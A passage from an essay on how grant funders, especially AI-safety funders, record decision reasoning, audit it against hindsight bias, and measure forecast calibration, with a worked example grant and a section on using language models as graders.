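This is weak evidence against decision journals. Only 194 people answered the follow-up, the difference was barely significant, and the score measures how people felt about a decision, which outcome bias can distort. Nobody in the trial compared an old record with what later happened, which is how people are supposed to learn from a journal. But the trial is a reason not to assume that a more structured decision is automatically better.

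There is stronger evidence that recorded reasons help the next person. Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, gave fifty master's students in Rome an imaginary hospital software project whose requirements had changed and whose original designers had left. Each student reconsidered two design decisions. For one, they could see only what the designers had chosen. For the other, they could also see the goals, how much each goal mattered and how well each alternative met it. Students made more correct decisions when they had the reasons, both alone and in teams of five, and they took no longer. A fund is in a similar position when a grant comes up for renewal and the person who investigated it has moved on.

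The participants were students in a classroom, though. In *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture*, a later review of this and other experiments, Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues (2010) consider it unclear how well such participants represent experienced designers. Grant decisions also have no answer key, so it would be harder to show that a second grantmaker had decided correctly.

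### What funders write down now

At Open Philanthropy, staff recommended each grant in an internal write-up. According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a write-up usually contains the case for the grant, reservations and uncertainties, and practical details. Staff can also add a table of predictions, with columns for the probability, the event, the deadline and the eventual score. The instructions suggest looking back through the write-up for expectations or worries that could become predictions, and giving a date instead of a phrase such as "in one year". The number of predictions per write-up ranges from three to eight and is similar across focus areas. Once the funder approves the grant, the predictions go into a database, and the investigator later marks each one true, false or not assessed.

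Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Prieto's, gave several reasons for stating forecasts as numbers. If an investigator writes that a grantee "seems likely" to reach a milestone, the person approving the grant cannot tell whether this means 55% or 90%. Numbers also make it easier to compare a grantee's performance with what the funder originally expected.

The wording of a prediction matters as much as its probability. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018, which anyone with a staff list could check. Another gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine. Because this prediction gives a single probability to several events, it would be false if the grantee hired everyone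 except the communications person, and the investigator would have learned very little.

By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and gone back to 858 of them. They left 115 of those unassessed because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition had never been met, or the grant had not gone ahead. Another 57 predictions had no end date. Such a prediction can come true but can never turn out false, because the event might still happen.

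The Long-Term Future Fund explains many of its grants in public, and its report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, is unusually open about disagreement. The fund gave $99,330 to a group that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely were not convinced that it was good enough. Some managers worried that the group was spreading itself too thin and that the quality of the sites might put newcomers off. The grant passed in a vote. The fund generally leans toward funding an application when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, on the theory that this finds more very successful grants than consensus does.

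The report also covers possible harms. The fund gave $40,000 to help two researchers turn their work on steering language models into an academic paper, although better steering could make AI more profitable and speed up its development. Zhang guesses that the managers made the right decision but says they often struggle with such cases.

Even so, these accounts are not decision records. Zhang wrote the highlighted ones, and the original investigators reviewed them. Several include the grants' results. One describes a grant toward a student's master's degree, then reports that he produced several publications and got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. A reader cannot tell how much the stated reasons reflect the managers' thinking at the time and how much they were improved once the good results were known. The accounts also include no probabilities.

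The managers do make one kind of record before the money goes out. They score each grant from −5 to +5, where 0 means no impact. One manager said the fund could later look back at grants with widely differing scores to see whether it should wait for consensus or pay for anything that excites one person. A score is quick to give and hard to reinterpret, but a manager who gives a +3 has not predicted any particular event.

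More recent public rationales can be less candid. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes five grants totalling over $1 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Founders Pledge gives specific reasons, stating that Google was the only major AI company tracking manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework, and that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 without the capacity to check for such risks. A reviewer could check the statement about Google in an afternoon by reading the other companies' frameworks.

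But the article contains no probabilities, no dissent and no doubts about whether the grants will work. It explains that a $200,000 grant to another group, Apart Research, pays for measurements that the AI Office needs before the August deadline. This would have been a good prediction if it had included a probability. Founders Pledge wrote the article for the public and may keep fuller records internally.

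### What it costs

Grantmakers have a reasonable excuse for writing so little, because it takes a lot of time. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in a public question session why the fund had not made formal forecasts about its grants. When he tried forecasting in his work on LessWrong, a discussion website, a set of forecasts that felt useful for judging performance took him at least five to ten hours to write. He added that it takes a long time to get five fairly disagreeable people to agree on wording that makes sense to all of them.

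The person who raised the subject replied that managers need not agree. Each could forecast whichever version of the question they preferred, and the fund could ignore any version that later turned out to be badly worded. This addresses the concern about disagreement but not the one about the hours required.

The manager's hours matter more for small grants. If a manager's time costs $75 an hour, ten hours cost $750. That is less than 1% of an $80,000 grant, but half of the $1,500 the fund gave one researcher for computing time on a benchmark of how well models follow instructions.

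Another participant proposed a forecast that takes less work. The fund would predict whether, 12 months later, a named person would rate their excitement about the grant at 7 or more out of 10. This should be someone the managers trust and who is likely to hear about the project anyway, so that getting the answer takes one short message. He had first suggested that managers predict their own future excitement, but worried that they would rationalise afterward. An outsider can also have outcome bias. He conceded that forecasts of this kind do little to explain a manager's thinking to colleagues or the public.

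Prieto reports that Open Philanthropy staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes and that the forecasts were still reasonably well calibrated overall, which suggests that Habryka's estimate is at the high end. The two figures are for different things, however, because Habryka wanted forecasts that would show whether a project had gone well, and a forecast made in seconds may be about whatever is easiest to predict.

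A fund can also record less. *The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with 75 master's students on which parts of a documented software decision people needed afterward. Keeping only the items the students needed at least half the time cut the record to about half its length. After a year or two, a fund could likewise drop whatever its reviewers never consult. It could also write full records only for larger or more contentious grants, much as the Alliance for Decision Education reserves the decision journal for a person's more significant decisions.

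### A complete record

The following record is for an imaginary grant of $80,000. Two researchers want to build a public benchmark, meaning a set of questions and a scoring method that anyone can use to compare how honest different language models are. All deadlines run from the date of the record.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and deciders | 3 March 2025. Managers A, B and C. None of them has worked with either applicant. |
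| Decision | Pay $80,000 for nine months' work: $40,000 now and $40,000 after four months. |
| Options considered | (a) The full grant. (b) A three-month pilot for $25,000, which is too short to produce anything a company could try. (c) A salary for a researcher moving into AI safety, which ranked slightly lower because two other funds are already considering it. |
| Premise: no AI company is building an equivalent (80%) | A searched the companies' published papers and asked staff at two companies. Nobody asked the others. |
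| Premise: the two can finish in time (70%) | One applicant built a smaller benchmark in five months. The other has never run a project. |
| Premise: at least one company will use it (40%) | A researcher at one company told A that it would be useful. No company has promised anything. |
| Premise: no other funder would pay (70%) | The applicants say that one fund has turned them down. A did not contact that fund. |
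| Strongest doubt | The questions may test whether a model knows the facts, and not whether it reports what it believes. A company could then raise its score with a better-informed model that is no more honest. |
| Dissent | Scores from −5 to +5: A +3, B +2, C −1. C voted no, because C expects companies to trust only the tests they build themselves. |
| What would change the decision | Before payment: evidence that a company will release an equivalent within a year, or a written offer from another funder. After four months: no draft that an outside researcher can run, in which case the fund keeps the second $40,000. |
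| Prediction: release (70%) | By 3 December 2025, anyone can download the questions and the scoring code free of charge. |
| Prediction: a company reports a score (25%) | By 3 September 2026, a company that trains its own large language models publishes a score on the benchmark for one of them. |
| Prediction: the fund wants to support the pair again (60%) | On 3 March 2026, at least two of the three managers say that they would pay the same two people for another project of similar size. |

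The managers see a 40% chance that a company will use the benchmark, although the case for the grant depends on a company doing so. Such odds are normal in hits-based giving, and readers can see them in the record. The managers see only a 25% chance that a company will publish a score by the deadline, because a company could use the benchmark privately or start using it after the deadline.

The percentages also let a reviewer calculate how much the managers must value success. Suppose the 40% allows for a late finish or a rival benchmark, and is independent of whether another funder would pay. The chance that a company uses a benchmark that would not exist without this grant is then 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%. Ignoring other benefits, such as the two researchers' experience, the grant makes sense only if that result is worth at least $80,000 / 0.28, or about $286,000, to the fund. A reviewer who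 thinks that value is too high can object on the day of the decision.

The entries beside the premises record what the managers believed and how far they checked. If a third company turns out to have been building a similar benchmark, the 80% alone would not show that the managers reasoned badly, since they had allowed a one-in-five chance of being wrong. A reviewer could still ask why A contacted only two companies when writing to the rest would have taken an hour.

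The prediction about supporting the pair again is the weakest of the three. The managers will settle it themselves a year later, when they know whether the benchmark came out on time. They could instead name an outside researcher who follows work on honesty in AI and predict that this person will rate the grant 7 or higher on 3 March 2026.

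## How is the reasoning checked afterwards?

A decision record helps only if somebody later reads it critically, preferably someone other than its author. In a process audit, reviewers grade a sample of a fund's records, and a checker then tests whether the stated reasons were true. The reviewers learn how the projects turned out only after both steps, because reviewers who know the results tend to let them sway their grades, as the Dutch medical supervisors did.

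Reviewers in a process audit also need to start from the decision. In 2007 outside evaluators gave the Packard Foundation an interim report on its campaign for preschool education in California. The programme director thanked them for a well-written document and added, "I don't know what to do with it." Julia Coffman, who led the evaluators, tells the story in an article she co-wrote for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. According to the article, one reason for such failures is that evaluators ask what happened and why, while a funder has to decide what to do. For the imaginary benchmark grant, reviewers would ask whether the fund should have paid $80,000 on 3 March 2025, given what it could have known that day, regardless of whether the benchmark became popular.

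### Choosing the decisions and hiding the results

The auditor should draw the sample at random from every decision the fund made in a given period. If staff choose the cases, they will tend to pick the memorable successes and failures. The auditor can still sample more heavily from large grants, where more money is at stake, and from split votes, where there is more to learn.

The sample has to include refusals, because a fund that rereads only its grants will never discover that it turned away strong projects. Outside researchers rarely get to study refusals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, note that American funding agencies have invoked exemptions to the freedom of information law to avoid disclosing unsuccessful applications. A fund's own auditor can see the refusals but may find only a line or two about each. The fund could pick one refusal in ten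 by lot on the day of the decision and write a full record for it.

Hiding the results is hard because AI safety is a small field, and a reviewer who follows it may recognise a project from its description and remember that it failed. Removing names helps a little. Reviewers from a neighbouring field are less likely to know the result, but they are less able to judge technical arguments. The surest method is to grade the record in the week the managers write it, when nobody knows the result. The auditor should also remove the managers' votes and scores, so that reviewers form their own opinion.

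### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that every reviewer applies. Decision analysts already have one in the six requirements that *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) sets out for judging a decision before anyone acts on it. Strategic Decisions Group, a consulting firm co-founded by Ronald Howard, developed the framework for companies. The table applies the six requirements to the benchmark grant.

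| Requirement | Question for the reviewer | The benchmark record |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Is the fund tackling the right problem, within sensible limits? | The managers do not explain why they want to measure honesty ahead of other problems. |
| Alternatives | Did the fund compare several real options? | They compared the grant with a cheaper pilot and with another researcher's salary. |
| Information | Did the fund gather relevant, reliable facts and state its uncertainty? | Each premise has a probability, but manager A asked staff at only two companies. |
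| Values | What does the fund want, and what would it give up to get it? | They want a company to use the benchmark, but never put a value on that. |
| Reasoning | Does the choice follow from the other entries? | Their odds imply that success must be worth about $286,000, and nobody worked this out. |
| Commitment | Will people act on the decision? | The fund keeps the second $40,000 if an outside researcher can't run a draft after four months. |

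In *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024), Spetzler, Winter and Meyer compare the six requirements to links in a chain, so a decision is only as good as its weakest requirement. If a reviewer gives the benchmark record 4 out of 10 for information and between 6 and 8 for the other five, the average might be 6.7, but the decision scores 4.

They also rate a link "100 percent" when further effort would not be worth the extra time or expense. A reviewer can use this rule to judge how much investigation was reasonable. The managers thought there was a 20% chance that some company was building an equivalent benchmark. Suppose that writing to the remaining companies had a one-in-four chance of exposing such a rival if it existed. An hour of emails would then have had a 5% chance of preventing an $80,000 mistake, making it worth up to $4,000. An hour of a manager's time cost only $75, so A stopped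 too soon.

The rubric fits grants badly in several places, starting with alternatives. Spetzler and colleagues warn companies against the "advocacy/approval trap", in which a project's champion makes the best possible case and the decision makers probe for flaws, then approve it if they find none. Grant applications work the same way, and applicants have no incentive to mention a rival project or a cheaper version of their own. Spetzler and colleagues recommend asking for several distinct options. In one of their cases, a Canadian oil company's engineers kept proposing to extract oil at a remote site and refine it there, and management kept refusing. When management insisted on other options, the analysis favoured extracting the oil and paying someone else to refine it.

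A funder can ask an applicant for a smaller or larger version of a project, but it mostly chooses among projects that other people thought of. The real alternatives to a grant are the other applications in the same round, so a reviewer who reads only one record can't fairly mark this requirement.

A company can usually express what it values in money, but an AI safety fund has no agreed unit for comparing a published test with a newly trained researcher. Two careful reviewers who disagree about what AI safety needs will also disagree about whether the fund chose the right frame. It is more practical for them to assess whether the managers stated their aims and stuck to them.

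The chain rule also fits poorly with hits-based giving, which does not require strong evidence. The 100 percent rule reduces this conflict, since a reviewer can give full marks for weak evidence if better evidence was unavailable or too expensive. Commitment depends largely on the grantee, who does the work, and it hardly applies when a grant is refused.

### Checking the premises

Reviewers who have only the record can see that A asked two companies, but they can't see what the other companies would have said, so a checker has to find out. Ideally the checker is not one of the reviewers, because anyone who contacts AI companies about a benchmark will probably hear what became of it.

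The checker doesn't need to test everything. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article cites the decision scientist Douglas Hubbard, who found that many of the variables in a typical decision model are worth nothing to measure, since no answer would change the recommendation. The checker should begin with the premises that could have stopped the grant, and reach one of four findings on each:

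- true;
- false, but the fund could not have known it at the time;
- false, and the fund could have discovered it with reasonable effort;
- too vague to test.

Suppose the two researchers release their benchmark in November 2025, ahead of the deadline, and a large AI company publishes a score on it the following June. Two of the managers' predictions have come true, including one they gave only a 25% chance. Judged by its results, this is one of the fund's best grants.

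The checker then tests the premise that no AI company was building an equivalent. Another AI company had announced on its website on 10 February 2025, three weeks before the decision, that it would release a public honesty benchmark that summer. A had searched the companies' published papers but not their announcements, and had contacted two companies but not this one. The premise was false, and the fund could easily have discovered that. The managers had written that such evidence would change their decision, so by their own standard they should have stopped.

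The managers might still have had good reason to make the grant. If a large company was about to release a rival benchmark, the managers might have put the chance that any company would use the funded one at 15% instead of 40%. Multiplied by the 70% chance that no other funder would pay, this lowers the chance of a success that depended on the grant from 28% to 10.5%. The grant would then make sense only if success were worth at least about $762,000 to the fund. Perhaps it was, but they never considered this. The success may also be smaller than it looks, because the company that published a score might otherwise have used the rival benchmark.

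In an otherwise identical case, the rival company makes no announcement and builds its benchmark in private. The checker writes to the company and learns that its staff were not allowed to discuss unreleased work with outsiders. The premise is still false, but the fund could not have known, even if it had emailed the company.

A premise can also be true by luck. The applicants told A that another fund had turned them down, and A took their word for it. If that fund confirms this, the checker should mark the premise "true" but add that A never asked the other fund. If the managers had written that the applicants were "well placed" to do the work, the checker could only have marked that claim too vague to test.

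These findings suit statements that were already true or false on the day of the decision. But a forecast, such as the 40% chance that a company would use the benchmark, can be reasonable and still not come true. The checker can examine the facts behind it, for example by contacting the researcher who told A that the benchmark would be useful. The probability can be judged only after the result is known, and preferably together with many other forecasts.

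"Could have discovered" is the finding most exposed to hindsight bias, because once the checker knows about the announcement, it seems obvious that A should have found it. Limiting a web search to pages dated before the decision doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became central to public debate only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Search engines rank old pages using newer knowledge, and some pages have changed since their stated date. A fairer test is to give the original question to someone who doesn't know the answer, with saved copies of old web pages and about as much time as a careful manager would have spent.

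A fund that checks four premises for each of 25 grants has 100 findings. If 12 of them are "false, and the fund could have discovered it", staff are missing a checkable fact on about one premise in eight, and the fund can see whether that rate falls the next year. The rate measures diligence, but it doesn't show whether diligent funds make better grants.

### Revealing the result

After each reviewer has graded the record and adjusted the grade in light of the checker's findings, the auditor reveals what happened to the project and asks for another grade. The fund should keep the adjusted grade as its verdict. If grades rise after successes and fall after failures, the auditor can use the size of the changes to see how strongly knowing the outcome influences these reviewers.

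Sometimes a reviewer has good reason to change the grade because the result points to a warning sign missing from the record. The reviewer should then name the missing fact and send it back to the checker, who can find out whether the managers could have known about it.

Reviewers whose grades stay the same could still be biased, since they may just be repeating their first answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did. A fund could measure the bias properly by giving the same records to a second group of reviewers who know the results from the start, and comparing the two sets of grades.

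### When each kind of evidence arrives

| Evidence | When it arrives | For the benchmark grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for the record | Within days | March 2025 |
| Findings on the premises | Within weeks or months | By June 2025 |
| Results of the predictions | Within a year or two | December 2025 to September 2026 |
| Impact | Many years later, or never | Whether any AI system became more honest because of the benchmark |

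Checking the premises early can help the researchers as well as assess the managers. In the version with the announcement, a checker in April 2025 would have found the announcement before the fund paid the second $40,000. The fund had promised that money on condition of a working draft, so withholding it would have been unfair. But the fund could have told the researchers about the rival and asked whether they wanted to change their plan.

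Open Philanthropy changed its follow-up in a similar direction, although it did not go as far as an audit. When it started making grants, it expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. It also thought it might benefit from the detailed reports that many funders require to show that grantees spent the money as intended. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) explains that the funder gave this up because it would learn little from closely tracking any one long shot. Staff replaced the planned reviews with informal phone calls to grantees about every six months.

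After each call, staff look for updates, lessons and impact. An update is news that raises or lowers their expectations of the grant. A lesson is a change in the investigator's view of how to give well. Impact means a major milestone that made the world better or worse. If a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, that is an update but usually not a lesson, because the investigator had already allowed for failure. When a grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the original predictions and tries to answer the questions raised in the first investigation. Follow-up was once meant to show whether the grantee kept its promises, but it now helps the funder find out whether its own expectations were right.

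One of the lessons came from a programme that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. It placed 58 farmers against a target of 150, and staff learned that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than they had expected. Largely for this reason, Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. After it ended, two of the participating farms obtained 59 visas for Haitian workers, and Davis concedes that the funder may have stopped too early.

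The check-ins leave gaps that an audit would fill. Investigators assess their own grants already knowing the results, and nobody checks in on applicants the funder refused. Lessons also tend to come from surprises. The benchmark grant met its goals, so its update would have been positive and might well have contained no lesson. Without one, A would go on searching only published papers.

### How far reviewers agree

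An audit is of little use if the grade depends mainly on who does the grading. Some of the research on whether experts agree about grant proposals is discouraging. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) replicated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques, so the assessments seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

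All the reviewers had the same instructions. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers, who was surprised that each reviewer was consistent but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A rubric that lists the criteria but doesn't say how much a given fault should affect the score would have the same problem.

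Erosheva and colleagues objected that the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the applications were all in roughly the top 18%. Reviewers find it hard to rank proposals that are all good. Using data on the full range of applications to the NIH and another American review body, Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at above 0.6. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect agreement).

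Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) also found, in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, that agreement between reviewers depends on the quality of the application. With a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. An auditor can therefore expect reviewers to agree about which records are bad, but should not read much into small differences between good ones.

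The largest recent study is by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, who collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews when a single one has reliability r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

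If r is 0.25, the combined reliability is 0.40 with two reviewers, 0.50 with three and 0.75 with nine, and researchers commonly call 0.75 good. At their actual reliabilities, the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Few funds could afford that many for an $80,000 grant.

A fund can estimate the average quality of its reasoning more precisely than the quality of any one decision. Suppose two reviewers separately grade each of 40 records, again with a reliability of 0.25. If single grades have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the fund's average grade is √(0.25/40 + 0.75/80), or 0.125. The first term covers real differences between records and the second covers noise from the reviewers. The average is fairly precise even though any single grade is mostly noise. This assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Adding reviewers won't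 correct a mistaken belief about AI safety that they all share.

Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most disagreement comes from how a particular reviewer reads a particular application. Reviewers with a more thorough role disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice more to argue about. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and structured forms to bring only small improvements. They also warn that agreement after a discussion may reflect social pressure, which is a reason to collect grades before reviewers talk to each other.

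All these studies concern the merit of proposals, not the quality of a funder's reasoning, which could be easier or harder to grade. Reviewers should find it easier to agree on the premises, since people seldom dispute facts such as whether a company's website carried an announcement on a given date.

### Language models as graders

Language models could supply the extra reviews cheaply. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses one to flag weak research proposals, which human experts then read quickly before anyone rejects them.

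In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested six small and medium-sized models that could run inside the funder's secure system, using 2,267 British applications. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, while the correlation between reviewers was 0.24. Given two proposals, the model would pick the one reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It saw only part of each application, and much stronger models now exist, so AI graders can probably do better than this.

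*Style over Substance?*, a 2026 study of AI reviewers, compared scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the average human reviewer more closely than another human reviewer did, at 0.882 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. But a grader can do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, which will never be far from the average. According to the study, agreement with people also does not rule out a bias towards certain styles of writing. An AI grader with such a bias might reward a well-written rationale over a well-founded one.

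AI graders are also sensitive to other people's opinions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores affect the scores a model gives. In the case where the researchers tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could check the evidence itself. The judge confirmed that a piece of database work had transferred all 200 rows correctly, but after reading a false "expert" opinion it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work. So an AI grader, like a human one, should not see the managers' scores.

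Keeping an AI grader from knowing the result is a bigger problem. If news that a company adopted the benchmark came out before a model's training data was collected, the model may have learned it, and deleting the result from the record won't change that. Knowing the result can also sway a model's judgment. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which models' comparisons of patients' histories shifted with the outcome, much as in human hindsight bias.

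Telling a model to ignore later events does not fully stop it from using what it knows about them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions from the website Metaculus and told them to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before the models' training ended, and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both, but they did much better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap.

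The questions settled later might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past those events, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped before them, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

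An auditor can't tell by reading a model's reasoning whether it used knowledge of later events. Li and colleagues found that more than 98% of the written reasoning they examined didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from that knowledge. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations and had the largest gaps.

The leak may also favour successful grants. The instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, and Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. A project that becomes famous leaves far more text than one that quietly fails, so an AI grader is more likely to recognise the successes and may rate the reasoning behind them too highly.

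Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had models score 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Their prompt repeatedly told the models to judge the proposals as of that year, but the models had learned from decades of later medicine. The best correlation with the original experts' scores was 0.33, about half the correlation between the experts themselves. The comparison can't show how much knowledge of later discoveries affected the models' scores.

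A safer approach is to use a model that cannot have information about the result. Some models seem to have information about events slightly after the official end date of their training data, so Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on the model's release date instead. For the benchmark grant, this means using a model released before November 2025, with no access to the web. Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents one that stops at 1999, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with a separate model for each yearly cut-off. According to the 2025 study, such models perform worse than ordinary modern ones, so they may be poor judges of a technical argument.

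A fund that keeps decision records can have the strongest available model grade each record on the day the managers finish it, and store the grade with the record. Years later, an auditor can use a grade that the grant's outcome could not have influenced.

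## How accurate have grantmakers' recorded predictions been?

Reviewers often disagree about written reasoning, but they have less room to disagree about whether a clearly worded prediction with a deadline came true. A fund that records enough predictions can measure how well its staff predict what grantees will do. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have both published such measurements, and Open Philanthropy's are more detailed.

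### Open Philanthropy's first six years

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016. *Internal Forecasts* explains that Open Philanthropy's decisions already depended on unstated predictions, and that the funder wanted to state them so it could check them later. That year it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

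By March 2022, 1,345 of the staff's 2,850 predictions had come due. Prieto's study, published that June, covers the 743 that staff had marked true or false, of which 382 had come true and 361 had not. Of the other predictions that were due, staff had left 115 unassessed and had not yet dealt with 487.

Prieto first looked at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. He sorted the predictions into ten bands by stated probability and counted how many in each came true. Predictions on the border between two bands went into the lower one, so a 30% prediction is in the 20–30% band.

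| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The share of predicted events that happened rises with the stated probability until the last band, where staff were nearly certain but only five of eight events happened. If each of those events had had a 95% chance, five or fewer would have happened less than 1% of the time. Eight predictions are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and Prieto's uncertainty range for it is about 35% to 83%. He advises the typical investigator to lower any probability that feels almost certain, but adds that calibration varies a lot from person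 to person.

Staff were also overconfident at the low end of the scale, though less so. In the lowest band, they gave an average probability of 6%, and 11% of the events happened. This is the same mistake as giving 94% to events that happen 89% of the time. The differences are small enough that Prieto considers the organisation reasonably well calibrated overall.

### Separating successes from failures

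A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Since about half of the events happened, an investigator who gave every event a 50% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but would have told the person approving the grants nothing about which milestones to expect. Forecasters also need resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

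The Brier score captures both. For n predictions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the formula is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)².

The managers of the imaginary benchmark grant gave a 70% chance that the benchmark would come out on time and a 25% chance that a company would publish a score. Both happened. The first prediction scores (0.70 − 1)², or 0.09, and the second scores (0.25 − 1)², or 0.56. The average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% both times, even though the project did better than they expected. We can learn very little about a forecaster from two predictions, so the score is useful only over a large number.

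Open Philanthropy's average over 743 predictions was 0.217. Half of them scored 0.16 or better, and 0.16 is the score for giving 60% to something that then happens. To find out where the average comes from, Prieto split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the shares of predictions that came true. Open Philanthropy's was 0.004, or a typical gap of about six percentage points.

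Base-rate uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened. Here b was 51%, so base-rate uncertainty was 0.250, which is also the score for giving every event a 51% chance.

Resolution is the average squared gap between each band's share and the overall share. In the lowest band, 11% of events happened, 40 points below the overall 51%, and 0.40 squared is 0.16. Doing the same for all ten bands, and weighting each by its number of predictions, gives 0.037. Putting the parts together:

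0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

With a base rate near 50%, the highest possible resolution is 0.25, and Open Philanthropy achieved about 15% of that. A calibrated forecaster would do equally well by sorting events into two equal groups, where 69% of one group and 31% of the other came true. The staff had a realistic idea of how uncertain they were but had only a limited ability to tell which milestones grantees would reach.

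Luke Muehlhauser argues that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that resolution requires gathering information about each question, which takes longer than the seconds or minutes staff usually spent. More time might improve the scores, but Prieto was unsure that it would be worth taking from investigators' other work. The questions may also have been hard to predict even with more research, as coin tosses are. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the figures.

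Comparisons with other forecasters don't establish how good Open Philanthropy's investigators are at forecasting. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large research tournament, scored about 0.21, and the community on the forecasting website Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups answered different questions than the investigators did, and their scores included revisions made as news arrived, while the investigators forecast once and never updated.

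### Why distant events were no harder to predict

About half of the predictions had a time horizon of two years or less, and only 13% had one of four years or more. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, although we would expect longer-range predictions to be less accurate.

He suspects this is because investigators chose their own questions. They may avoid distant events that look impossible to predict and choose ones that depend on a well-defined process. For example, predicting that a research project will produce a certain finding is about as hard over four years as over two, because the number of steps is the same.

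Other forecasting records fit this explanation. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. On PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own questions, longer-range forecasts scored better. Prieto had not tested the explanation on data collected for that purpose, and his result gives no reason to trust a grantmaker's forecast about AI in ten years as much as one about a grantee's hiring next year.

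### Who chose and scored the predictions

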